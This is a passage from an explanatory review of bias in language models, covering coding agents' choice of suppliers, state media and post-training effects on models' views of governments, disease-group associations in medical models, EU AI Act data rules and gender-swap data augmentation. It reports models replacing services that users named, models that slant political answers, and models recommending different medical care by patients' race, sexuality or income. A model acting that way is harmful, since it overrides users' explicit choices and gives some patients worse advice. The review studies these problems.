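A more recent study, *What Fable Actually Chooses* (2026), comes from Amplifying, a firm that sells benchmarks to software companies. Amplifying ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on four new projects with requests such as "add caching". Using the model Fable 5, Claude Code gave 810 responses, 761 of which contained an identifiable choice.

The agent picked Stripe for payments all 21 times, and GitHub Actions for automated testing and release all 55 times. Its choices varied more in other categories. It picked Amazon's S3 for file storage 30% of the time and Vercel for deployment half the time, including all 15 times for projects built with the web framework Next.js.

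The most common choice overall was to use no supplier. Fable 5 wrote the feature itself in 21.4% of cases, compared with 11% for the older Sonnet 4.5. Sometimes there was a practical reason, such as a service that required an account only a person could create. Being well known also did not guarantee that the agent would choose a service. It never chose LaunchDarkly, an established service for switching features on and off, although 38% of the relevant answers mentioned it as an alternative or in passing.

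Amplifying also compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, which has the same training cutoff. On 248 shared prompts, the two models agreed 95% of the time on whether to use a supplier and 80% on the exact tool. Amplifying concludes that training data doesn't determine which brand a model chooses, but models with the same cutoff can be trained on different data. Some of the disagreement is also probably random, so the 80% needs to be compared with how often one model picks the same tool when given the same prompt twice.

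Defaults matter less in existing projects. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents proposed to public software projects. Only 1.3% added an outside package that the project didn't already require. The agents used 3,988 different external libraries, but much of that variety probably reflects what the projects already contained.

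*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) found the same deference in an experiment on coding style. Four agents made the same default choices in 359 of 360 runs on projects with no relevant examples. When the existing code did the opposite, they followed it in 359 of 360 runs.

### Prompts that change the choice

Zhang, Zhai and colleagues tried several prompting remedies on a smaller set of programs, chosen to include many that triggered replacements. The replacement rate for this set was therefore about 30%, compared with the usual 2%. Telling the model to keep the named service and provider reduced the rate to about 10%, while a general instruction not to change the service reduced it to 20%.

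Asking for a fair and objective answer seemed to backfire, raising the rate to about 44%. But an instruction to answer quickly had almost the same effect, so the mention of fairness may not be the cause.

For new programs, asking the model for five versions using different services was the only prompt that clearly reduced concentration. It lowered the average Gini coefficient from 0.86 to 0.76, but the model had to write five programs when the user needed one.

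Twist and colleagues found a simpler remedy for programming languages, telling two models to rank the suitable languages first and use the ranking to decide. The most-used language then matched the model's original top recommendation in 8 of 10 cases, up from 3. GPT-4o-mini switched from Python to C++ for every version of the trading platform.

Listing the options doesn't always help, because their order affects the choice. When Catal and colleagues gave agents a list of providers, the agents chose their own maker's services 67% of the time if these came first and 30% if they came last. Blankenstein and colleagues greatly reduced the bias with a method that keeps only the tools that can do the job and then picks one at random. Random selection suits interchangeable weather services better than cloud platforms, where price, location and existing contracts matter.

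### Small suppliers and safe choices

A supplier that models overlook or replace can lose customers for years, because moving a finished program to another provider is expensive. This allocative harm may also reinforce itself. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) warns of a cycle in which popular languages get better model support because they are common in training data, leaving less room for alternatives.

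The main defense of favoring familiar tools is that they are often better for the user. Twist and colleagues acknowledge that established libraries tend to be well maintained and to produce more reliable programs. Models also make fewer mistakes with familiar tools. Jain and colleagues found that GPT-4o wrote valid calls 93.7% of the time for cloud functions that appeared more than 100 times in The Stack v2, but only 38.6% of the time for those that appeared ten times or fewer.

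But part of that advantage comes from the model's training rather than the service's quality, and giving the model better information can reduce it. When Jain and colleagues gave StarCoder2-3B, a small coding model, a short description and specification of the right function, its share of valid calls rose from 41.8% to 87.1% across all the functions tested. However, when the documentation search found the right page only half the time, the share of valid calls to common functions fell from 84.4% to 67.3%.

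## State media in training data and answers about governments

A government that controls the press influences what people write about it, and some of that text ends up in training data. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2026, argue that this makes chatbots' answers more favourable to such governments. Their evidence is a chain of six studies, most of them about "state-coordinated media", meaning text that the Chinese state scripts or curates:

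1. They searched an open training corpus for text matching state-coordinated media.
2. They tested whether commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from it.
3. They trained an open model on more of it and checked whether its answers changed.
4. They put the same political questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English.
5. They repeated this test with questions from real users.
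6. They compared answers about 37 countries with different levels of press freedom.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* says that none of the studies alone could prove the claim.

### State text in the corpus

The researchers searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text, for Chinese documents that shared many five-word sequences with state-coordinated media. They found 3.1 million, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, and this figure is more relevant to political questions.

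A match shows shared wording, but the government may not have published the page. The comparison with Wikipedia counts documents and doesn't measure their influence, and some developers repeat Wikipedia text several times in training.

Commercial developers could have removed such text from their training data. To check, Waight and colleagues gave commercial models the first half of phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models produced the expected ending 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from general web text. This suggests that the training data included such material, but doesn't show how much.

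### Training a model on scripted news

The third study is the only one of the six in which the researchers changed the training data themselves. They continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an older open model from Meta, on three kinds of Chinese text, including news scripted by the state. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's government more favourably than the original model did almost 80% of the time.

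If the extra training had made no difference, the figure would have been about 50%. It measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, but some changes were large. In an example from Good Authority, the original model was asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy and answered that it was. After training on state-coordinated documents, it answered that China was a democratic country.

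The comparison texts matter because Llama 2 learned mostly from English, so almost any Chinese text might move it towards the way Chinese writers describe their government, whether or not the state helped write that text. Comparing the trained model only with the original would therefore mix the effect of state scripting with the effect of more Chinese. Researchers can separate the two by comparing models trained on equal amounts of different Chinese texts, and the test is better when the texts are more alike in other ways.

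The effect also carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese. These languages share tokens with Chinese, so training that changes how the model uses a token in one language can change its answers in another.

The researchers wanted to know how a model would differ if its original data had contained less state media, and extra training only approximates this. They acknowledge that recent training documents influence models more, and here the scripted news came last. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among a vast amount of other text, some of it critical of China's government. A commercial developer would then put the model through far more post-training.

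When comparing countries, Chan and colleagues avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on different mixtures of data. Doing the same with a large model would be very expensive. The Llama experiment therefore shows that scripted news can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show how much such news has changed the answers of ChatGPT or Claude.

### The same question in two languages

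Chinese state media is mostly written in Chinese, so if it influences a commercial model, the model's answers about China should be more favourable when the prompt is in Chinese. Nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing the prompt language, and judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions and with questions about Russia and North Korea, and it was stronger in larger models.

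The baseline here is the model's own answer in English, and English-language writing about China has its own slant. A gap between the two answers therefore doesn't show which is more accurate, or how much of the gap comes from state control. Chinese writers might describe their country more warmly than foreigners do even with a free press.

The last study addresses this by looking beyond China. The researchers chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language, so that one country's media would dominate the text in that language. Where the press was less free, models' answers in the national language were more favourable to the government than their answers in English. Where the press was freest, there was little difference, and the national-language answers were sometimes slightly less favourable. So a general tendency to write warmly about one's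 own country can't explain the whole pattern.

This is still a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much text exists in their languages and how well models handle it. But the pattern seems durable. The models in the paper were out of date by the time it appeared, so the team repeated the analyses with newer ones, including GPT-5.5 on 38 countries, and reports that the findings held.

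The fairness concern is partly about people whom state media leaves out. If dissidents can't publish, their accounts will be scarce in the training data, and a model may describe the country largely as its government does, which is a representational harm. Readers can't easily notice this, because a chatbot presents the official account without naming the newspaper it came from. The team has no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models this way, but expects them to try.

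### Favouritism that appears after pretraining

The strongest evidence for a different explanation is Bladon and Bent's finding that most models are close to neutral between countries until post-training.

The test used 79 invented disputes, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, with 28 pairs of countries. Bladon and Bent took several precautions against accidental patterns:

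- Each country appeared both as the aggressor and as the defender.
- Each country appeared both first and second in the list of answers.
- The model had to say which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably.

The main results come from the 31 disputes where models usually gave opposite answers to these two questions, as a model with a real preference should.

They measured preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of one probability divided by another:

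ln(P(China) / P(other country)).

A score of 0 means the model is equally likely to choose either country. The score is positive if the model favours China and negative if it favours the other country. If a model chooses China 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 and the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.1. If it chooses China 25% of the time, the log-odds are about −1.1. Unlike percentages, log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and adding a fixed amount to them always multiplies the odds by the same factor.

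The average score of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 rose from −0.15 before post-training to +2.91 after it, which multiplied the model's odds of choosing China by about 21. The next table converts the average scores of all four Chinese models to the equivalent chance of choosing China.

| Model | Before post-training | After post-training | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 (46%) | +2.91 (95%) | +3.06 |
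| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 (19%) | −0.10 (48%) | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 (44%) | +0.17 (54%) | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 (38%) | −0.72 (33%) | −0.25 |

The three Western models, from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral, shifted against China by 0.72 to 2.04. All seven models except Yi therefore shifted towards their developer's country or region.

Post-training also tends to narrow a model's range of answers, but that can't explain why Qwen's score changed from negative to positive. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues derived, post-training raises the base model's probabilities to a power, which multiplies the log-odds by that exponent. An exponent of 2 would turn −0.15 into −0.30, a slightly stronger preference against China. A positive exponent can't change the score's sign, so something in Qwen's post-training must have shifted its answers in China's favour,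 or revealed a preference that the test had missed.

### How strong is the pattern?

Six out of seven is fairly weak evidence, because if each model had moved at random, at least six would have moved in the same direction relative to their makers' countries one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of each shift gives stronger evidence (p = 0.032), but it still rests on seven models. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China.

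A shift against China also doesn't imply that a model favours its home country. Mistral's French model disfavoured France when asked in English, with a score of −1.46, and favoured it only when asked in French, at +0.45. This comparison is shaky because the model gave only 9% of its probability to the two permitted answers in English, compared with 60% in French. The rest went to other ways of starting a reply.

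Qwen's preference is easier to trust. Telling the model to answer as neutrally as possible reduced its score on the "more justifiably" question from +3.09 to +1.37, still odds of about 4 to 1. The preference also extended to invented countries. Of eight names, Qwen most favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" and least favoured the English-sounding "Bretherland", while Mistral's model ranked "Bretherland" first.

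But the effect was much smaller when Qwen explained its reasoning before choosing. Its score fell to +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to 1, and its final choices were split almost evenly because it tended to pick whichever country was listed second. A user who reads a full answer may therefore see much less favouritism than the main result suggests.

Nobody outside these companies knows which part of post-training caused the shifts. Bladon and Bent stress that a developer might have intended them or produced them by accident while training a model to be helpful and harmless. Chinese companies have a legal reason to adjust political answers. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, they must register AI services with the country's internet regulator before a public launch and keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. Such rules could lead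 developers to change a model's training or to filter its answers afterwards, and a test of downloaded models wouldn't detect the filtering.

### Political positions in base models

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found political leanings in both the data and the base models. They sampled English documents used to train OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose training data barely overlap, and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

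Left-leaning documents were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones in the pretraining data, and 4.5 and 6.3 times as common in two post-training datasets for OLMo 3. But political documents of any kind made up only about 2.5% of the post-training data, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining data.

The team then measured support for eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state and stricter limits on migration. For each policy, they subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided the result by the sum of both. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the score is 200/400, or 0.5. They compared these scores with the models' responses to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. They put each statement to a model 2,160 times with varied wording.

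The positions in the data and in the models correlated at 0.88. Most base models already showed this relationship, and it persisted through post-training. Political leanings in general are therefore unlikely to begin with post-training, though Qwen's preference for China might.

However, the positions in the pretraining datasets were very similar across the eight policies, so the correlation mostly shows that models' answers favor the policies favored in their training data, not that answers differ between models trained on different data. Eight policies is also a small sample. If the correlation was calculated from one point per policy, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.46 to 0.98.

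### Do models favour their home countries?

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral in March 2025 to rate six world leaders, six countries and regions, and the United Nations from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable). Their study, *Do language models favor their home countries?*, appeared in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*.

Whether DeepSeek appears to favour China depends on the comparison. It rated Xi Jinping higher than the three Western models did, but it consistently rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, higher than Xi, and it gave its highest country ratings to Taiwan and Japan. Mistral, a French model, didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did. Grok rated Volodymyr Zelenskyy very highly, contrary to the stated views of Elon Musk, who runs the company that makes it.

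Chang and colleagues see DeepSeek's high ratings of Western leaders as a sign that models inherit the views of their sources, many of which are in English. DeepSeek also rated Xi and China higher when the questions were in Chinese. GPT-4o's ratings varied with language in a broadly similar way, although it rated Xi much lower. GPT-4o's developer is American, so the developer's nationality can't be the only reason language matters.

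The researchers also found that when DeepSeek rated Xi, its written reasoning repeatedly mentioned avoiding topics such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, which its final answer left out. They treat this as direct evidence of a rule against discussing them. It may be, but a model can also learn to write such sentences from examples, without explicit instruction.

The team tested whether favouritism could spread falsehoods by telling DeepSeek and GPT-4o to adopt a given opinion of a leader, then asking how far they agreed with false claims. The more favourable the assigned opinion, the more the models agreed with flattering claims, such as that Vladimir Putin rides bears. The assigned opinion had less effect on agreement with hostile claims, especially in GPT-4o. Because the researchers assigned the opinions, the experiment doesn't show whether a model's own views have the same effect.

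### How both explanations can be true

The studies of state media and of post-training measured different things. Waight and colleagues tested how favourably a model describes a government, mostly by comparing its answers in different languages. Bladon and Bent tested which of two countries a model sides with, and left out the topics on which Chinese developers' preferences are probably strongest, such as Taiwan and Tiananmen. A model could side with neither country in a border dispute and still repeat an official account of how China's parliament works.

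Even on a single question, both causes could operate at once. Suppose that state media in the pretraining data adds 0.5 to a model's log-odds of favouring China, and post-training adds 3. These invented scores show what researchers would find:

| | Without state media | With state media |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.6 (35%) | −0.1 (48%) |
| Post-trained model | +2.4 (92%) | +2.9 (95%) |

The base model in the right-hand column is close to neutral only because state media offset text that was less favourable to China. Comparing it with the finished model in that column would suggest that post-training created the bias, but a neutral base model doesn't show that state media had no influence. If adding state media shifts a model's answers in an experiment, that doesn't show that most of a finished model's bias came from state media either.

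In Bladon and Bent's own data, all seven base models became more favourable to China when the disputes were in Chinese, by between 0.06 and 0.81, which fits an influence from pretraining. The shifts were mostly small, but if language made no difference, all seven would move in the same direction only about one time in 64. After post-training, five of the seven models still shifted that way. Claude wrote the Chinese versions in the style of Xinhua, China's state news agency, so the style, and not only the language, may have affected the answers.

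To fill all four cells of the table with measurements, researchers would have to train a model with and without state media, then give both versions the same post-training. Until someone does that, open models such as OLMo are a partial substitute. Their developers publish the training data and snapshots from each stage, so researchers can see when a preference appears and what data the model had just been trained on.

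<!-- Editor's note: the researcher's note on S2 (the gwern.net copy of the Nature paper) says the tool marked that paper "not to be used" under any address, so I did not draw on it. The Nature studies are told from the authors' project site and their Good Authority article. As a result, the section does not identify the two comparison texts in the Llama 2 experiment or give their results. -->

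## Diseases and patient groups in medical language models

Open training data also lets researchers check what a model could have learned about illness. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) ranked patient groups for each disease by how often the group's name appears near the disease in training text, by how strongly a model links the two, and by how common the disease is in that group in the United States. A model that underestimates a group's risk could give people in that group worse medical advice.

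### Three rankings for each disease

The text was the Pile, a collection that Schwöbel and colleagues also searched for country names. Two doctors compiled keywords and synonyms for 89 diseases, six racial or ethnic groups and three gender groups. A program then counted how often a disease word and a group word appeared within 50, 100 or 250 tokens of each other. The choice of distance did not change the top ranks.

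These counts are crude. A passage about white blood cells can count as a mention of white people, because software that tells the two meanings apart was too slow to run on so much text. The counts also don't distinguish between a sentence that calls a disease rare in a group and one that calls it common.

To get a model's ranking, the team filled in ten sentence patterns, such as "[disease] is more common in [group] patients", with every disease and group. They averaged the model's logits (raw scores that it converts into probabilities) for the ten sentences and ranked the groups by the result.

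The real rates came from a US national health survey published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Comparable figures existed for only 15 of the 89 diseases, and some don't match the disease name well. For example, 5.7% of white people are listed as having a perforated ulcer. Perforated ulcers are a rare emergency, so that figure presumably covers ulcers in general.

### Diabetes in text, model and reality

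For diabetes, the table compares the counts with the ranking from Meta's Llama 3 70B and with the recorded age-adjusted rates. This comparison omits Pacific Islanders, the sixth group.

| Group | Count near "diabetes" in the Pile | Llama 3 rank | Recorded cases per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 129,358 (1st) | 2nd | 860 (5th) |
| Black | 73,293 (2nd) | 3rd | 1,310 (3rd) |
| Asian | 28,723 (3rd) | 1st | 1,140 (4th) |
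| Hispanic | 24,370 (4th) | 5th | 1,320 (2nd) |
| Indigenous | 13,062 (5th) | 4th | 2,350 (1st) |

Indigenous Americans have the highest rate and the lowest count. Chen and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of groups:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Five groups make ten pairs. The text and the real rates put only one pair in the same order, with Black people above Asian people, so tau is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8. Llama 3 and the real rates match on two pairs, which gives −0.6. Llama 3 and the text match on seven, which gives 0.4. Meta hasn't published Llama 3's training data, so the text, which comes from the Pile, is only a stand-in for it.

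Mentions of men appear near the word "diabetes" slightly more often than mentions of women (407,680 times against 398,821). Men also have a higher recorded rate of diabetes (1,020 per 10,000 against 890), but Llama 3 ranked women first.

### A link, or just a common word?

*Cross-Care* studies association bias, but its raw counts are also affected by representation bias. For all 15 diseases, the Pile mentioned White people most often and Black people second most often, which suggests that the ranking mostly reflects how often the Pile mentions each group overall.

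Dividing by each group's total count for the 15 diseases removes much of this effect. Diabetes then makes up 27.3% of the total for Asian people, 25.5% for Hispanic people, 24.9% for Indigenous people, 21.9% for white people and 20.7% for Black people. White people fall from first to fourth. Tau with the real rates rises from −0.8 to 0, which means the ranking is no longer nearly the reverse of the real one but is still a poor guide to which groups have more diabetes.

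Llama 3's rankings have the same weakness. The model ranked Asian people first, Hispanic people last and women above men for all 15 diseases, and it ordered the racial groups in only three different ways. Much of its ranking may therefore come from a general tendency to assign a high probability to "Asian" before "patients", whatever the disease. Subtracting each group's average score across all diseases would help isolate the associations specific to diabetes.

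### Why equal mention is the wrong target

Recorded rates are a better target than equality for a model's associations between diseases and patient groups, because disease rates differ between groups. Indigenous Americans have diabetes 2.7 times as often as white Americans, and a model that linked it equally to every group would hide a risk that matters for screening. Equal shares of men and women can be a reasonable target for pictures of engineers, since being a woman doesn't make someone less suited to the job.

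The choice of real-world figure matters because a disease can be more common in one group while most patients belong to another. In a town with 10,000 white and 1,000 Indigenous residents, 860 white and 235 Indigenous residents would have diabetes at the recorded rates. Most of the town's diabetes patients would be white, although diabetes would be more common among its Indigenous residents.

The ten sentence patterns include both kinds of statement, but most are about rates. Word counts are closer to statements about numbers of patients, because text that described every American patient once would mention white patients most often. Some of the gap that *Cross-Care* found between text and reality therefore comes from comparing numbers of mentions with rates, and that part doesn't show that the text is wrong.

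Recorded disease rates are also biased. People who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed diseases, so a group with poor access to care can look healthier than it is. A model trained to match these rates would repeat that error.

### How closely models followed text and reality

The cleanest comparison uses Pythia and Mamba, two families of open models trained on the Pile. At every size, the models' rankings of racial and gender groups for each disease had near-zero agreement with real disease rates. The rankings usually agreed more with the training text, especially on gender, but only to a limited extent. The group that models ranked first for a disease often wasn't the one the text mentioned most with it, and for gender the match generally weakened as models grew.

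The paper's introduction therefore overstates the match when it says that the models' rankings align with the text regardless of size. Both put Pacific Islanders last, but the models put Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease, while the text put Indigenous people there for 86 of the 89. The models' rankings matched the text no better for frequent diseases than for rare ones. If exposure alone explained the rankings, the models should have followed the counts more closely.

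Chen and colleagues also tested models with other training data, including Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, with up to 72 billion parameters. The tau between these models' rankings and real rates ranged from −0.73 to 0.33, with a median of −0.05. The better scores for gender don't necessarily reflect medical knowledge, because men have the higher rate for nine of the 15 diseases. A model that always ranked men first would get nine right and six wrong, for a score of 0.20, and many of the models tested in French, Spanish and Chinese scored exactly 0.20.

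The language of the sentence often changed which group a model ranked first. Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first for all 89 diseases in English and Black people first for all 89 in French. In Chinese, it ranked white people first for 61. US disease rates don't depend on the language of the question, so at most one of these patterns could match them. However, the sentences listed in the paper don't specify a country, and a French sentence about patients may not refer to Americans.

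Alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, didn't reliably help. In English, it raised Llama 2 70B's gender score from −0.60 to 0.33 in the chat version, which ranked the sexes correctly for ten diseases instead of three. In Chinese, the same training lowered the gender score from 0.07 to −0.60, and the score for race in English stayed at −0.17. Further training on medical text barely helped either, moving Llama 2's score for race in English only to −0.14.

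### The same patient with a different label

Several newer studies test medical advice directly, rather than a ranking of groups. They give a model the same case many times and change only the description of the patient.

According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The models more often directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, and advanced imaging more often for patients with high incomes. The review adds that clinical guidelines don't justify these differences.

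Unnecessary care can harm patients. Invasive procedures carry risks, and sending someone with a broken wrist for a psychiatric assessment because of their sexuality wastes their time and is a representational harm. Withholding a scan from a poorer patient who needs it is an allocative harm.

*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on the newer GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups. The pattern also varies between developers. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a study of three Chinese models, found that Alibaba's Qwen suggested less pain medication for women, while Baichuan was the most likely to leave ethnic minorities out of the teaching cases it wrote.

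A study of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service OpenAI launched in January 2026, had a different result. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes 60 scenarios, each tested under 16 conditions that varied race, gender, social circumstances and barriers to care. In the abstract reproduced by Medical Brief, the researchers report no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care, but they could not rule out clinically important differences.

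That caution is warranted, because 960 answers are few for this purpose. If they were split evenly between two racial groups, a simple comparison could easily miss a difference of five percentage points. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* also reports that the service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, a more basic problem that treating groups equally would not fix.

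All these tests use written cases, and patients rarely present themselves as a paragraph with a label attached. The team behind the nine-model study plans to simulate longer conversations and try models in hospitals, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

### Does a skewed ranking lead to worse advice?

Nobody has shown that a model's disease rankings affect its clinical advice. Chen and colleagues left the effect on clinical decisions to future work, and the studies of patient cases tested advice without tracing it to disease rankings. Some of the largest differences in advice also involve sexuality, housing and income, which *Cross-Care* didn't count.

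In theory, a wrong belief about disease rates should matter most when there is little other evidence. Suppose that a model assumes an Indigenous patient has the white rate of diabetes, 8.6%, when the true rate for the patient's group is 23.5%. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of disease by the same factor in both cases:

| Evidence | Estimate from the wrong rate | Estimate from the right rate |
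|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6% | 23.5% |
| Vague symptom, 3 times as common with diabetes | 22% | 48% |
| Strong test result, 50 times as common with diabetes | 82% | 94% |

The error would do more harm when a model suggests whom to test than when it interprets a positive result. A fair test would measure a model's rankings and its advice for the same diseases, then check whether the advice is worst for the groups it ranks least accurately.

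*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) provides the closest evidence that training data can affect decisions. It compared models trained on 89 billion tokens of healthcare data with models trained on general web text. The healthcare models recommended opioids too often for some groups, including American Indians and Alaska Natives, and too rarely for elderly patients. The web-trained models had different patterns. But the biases also varied with model design and were often unpredictable, so counting words in the training text would probably not have predicted them.

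### What European law requires of the data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act regulates the training data of "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices. Software counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Developers must examine their data for biases that could harm health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, including of the people on whom the system will be used.

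This standard is closer to matching the real patient population than to giving every group an equal share. Paragraph 4 of the European Union's *Article 10* (2024) adds that data must reflect the geographical setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. A tool for hospitals in Portugal therefore couldn't rely on the US rates in *Cross-Care* alone. Representative data can still contain association bias.

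Checking for this bias may require knowing patients' ethnicity or health, which EU law treats as sensitive data. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the rules on this from Article 10 to a new Article 4a. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias only when strictly necessary, and only if they meet conditions such as these:

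- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
- They restrict access, use protections such as pseudonyms, and don't pass the data to anyone else.
- They delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if its retention period ends.
- They record why they needed it.

The amendment also lets developers and users of other AI systems process sensitive data for this purpose under the same safeguards, but doesn't require them to look for bias. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

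It also postponed the duties themselves. The data rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. One reason is that the technical standards are late. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that European Parliament Research keeps up to date. The Commission may also limit some duties, including those in Article 10, for products whose safety laws already give equal protection.

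Even then, these rules may not cover a general chatbot that people ask about their symptoms, because the intended purpose is the one its provider states in instructions, advertising and technical documents, as Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance* sets out. A company that builds a medical device on someone else's language model would also struggle to show whom the pretraining text represents, because it usually can't inspect that text.

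## Swapping gendered words in training text

Many attempts to correct association bias in language models have started with jobs, where equal links to men and women are a more reasonable target than for diseases. The best-known remedy, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of each training sentence with the gendered words swapped.

### How a swap works, and how it fails

Take the sentence "The doctor went to his home", an example from *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings* (2023). A program processes it in three steps:

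1. It looks for words on a list of gendered pairs, such as "actor" and "actress", and finds "his".
2. It replaces the word with its partner, which gives "The doctor went to her home".
3. It adds the new sentence to the training text and keeps the old one.

If 80 sentences link doctors with men and 20 link them with women, adding a gender-swapped copy of each sentence gives 100 of each. This works for any starting split, so there is no need to count the sentences first. The target is therefore equal shares of men and women in every job, whatever the real shares are. The drawback is that the training text roughly doubles in size, according to *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021).

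*Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) reports a program turning "Amy received her Bachelor of Science" into "Frank received his Spinster of Science", because the word list pairs "bachelor" with "spinster". English pronouns can also cause errors, since "her" can correspond to "his" or "him". To turn "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of him", the program has to work out the grammatical role of each "her".

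Other copies are grammatical but false. *It's All in the Name* (2019) cites a passage about Elizabeth in which "she" and "queen" become "he" and "king". In medical text, a sentence about a woman's ovarian cancer would become one about a man's.

The method dates from 2018, when Zhao, Wang and colleagues, in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, took software that works out whom a pronoun refers to and added copies of its training data with the gendered words swapped. About 80% of the people in the original data had male pronouns, according to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022). Kaiji Lu and colleagues named the method in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018).

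Simple swapping fails in languages such as Spanish and Hebrew, where other words must agree with a noun's gender. In Spanish, changing "el profesor cansado" (the tired teacher) to "la profesora cansada" alters all three words. Ran Zmigrod and colleagues addressed this in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (2019). Their program analyses the sentence, changes one noun, identifies which other words must change and rewrites them. It reduced stereotyping by an average factor of 2.5 across four languages, according to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022).

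### Three tests of stereotyping

Most of the evidence on swapping comes from three benchmarks:

- **WinoBias** tests whether a model matches pronouns to jobs by stereotype. Each sentence mentions two people by their jobs and includes a pronoun that refers to one of them. Zhao and colleagues found that three older systems did better when the right answer fitted the stereotype, by an average of 21.1 points on a standard accuracy score.
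- **StereoSet** offers a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated way to complete a text. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, covered gender, profession, race and religion. The stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which a model finds the stereotypical version more likely than the anti-stereotypical one, so 50 means no overall preference. A separate language score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful version to the unrelated one.
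- **CrowS-Pairs** contains 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "women" and "men". According to *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), American crowdworkers wrote them to cover nine kinds of bias found in the United States. The ideal score is again 50.

### Removing "he" late in pretraining

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, tested whether changing pronouns during pretraining changes a model's stereotypes. They had trained the Pythia models on the same text in the same order, saving 154 snapshots of each. They went back to the snapshots with 21 billion tokens (7% of pretraining) left and repeated the rest of the training on the same text, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones.

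They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion model, they also tried changing the last 21% of the text. Unlike counterfactual data augmentation, this was a one-way replacement that didn't keep the original sentences, so the models saw almost no masculine pronouns for the rest of their training.

The share of stereotypical answers on WinoBias fell at every model size, and the largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. The CrowS-Pairs gender score also fell at every size, most clearly for the larger models, which had been more biased. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, fell only slightly.

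A lower WinoBias score doesn't necessarily mean that a model treats men and women equally. In this version of the test, the model chose between two pronouns, such as "him" and "her", for each job. If half the jobs are stereotypically male and half female, the share of stereotypical answers is

0.5 + (M − F)/2,

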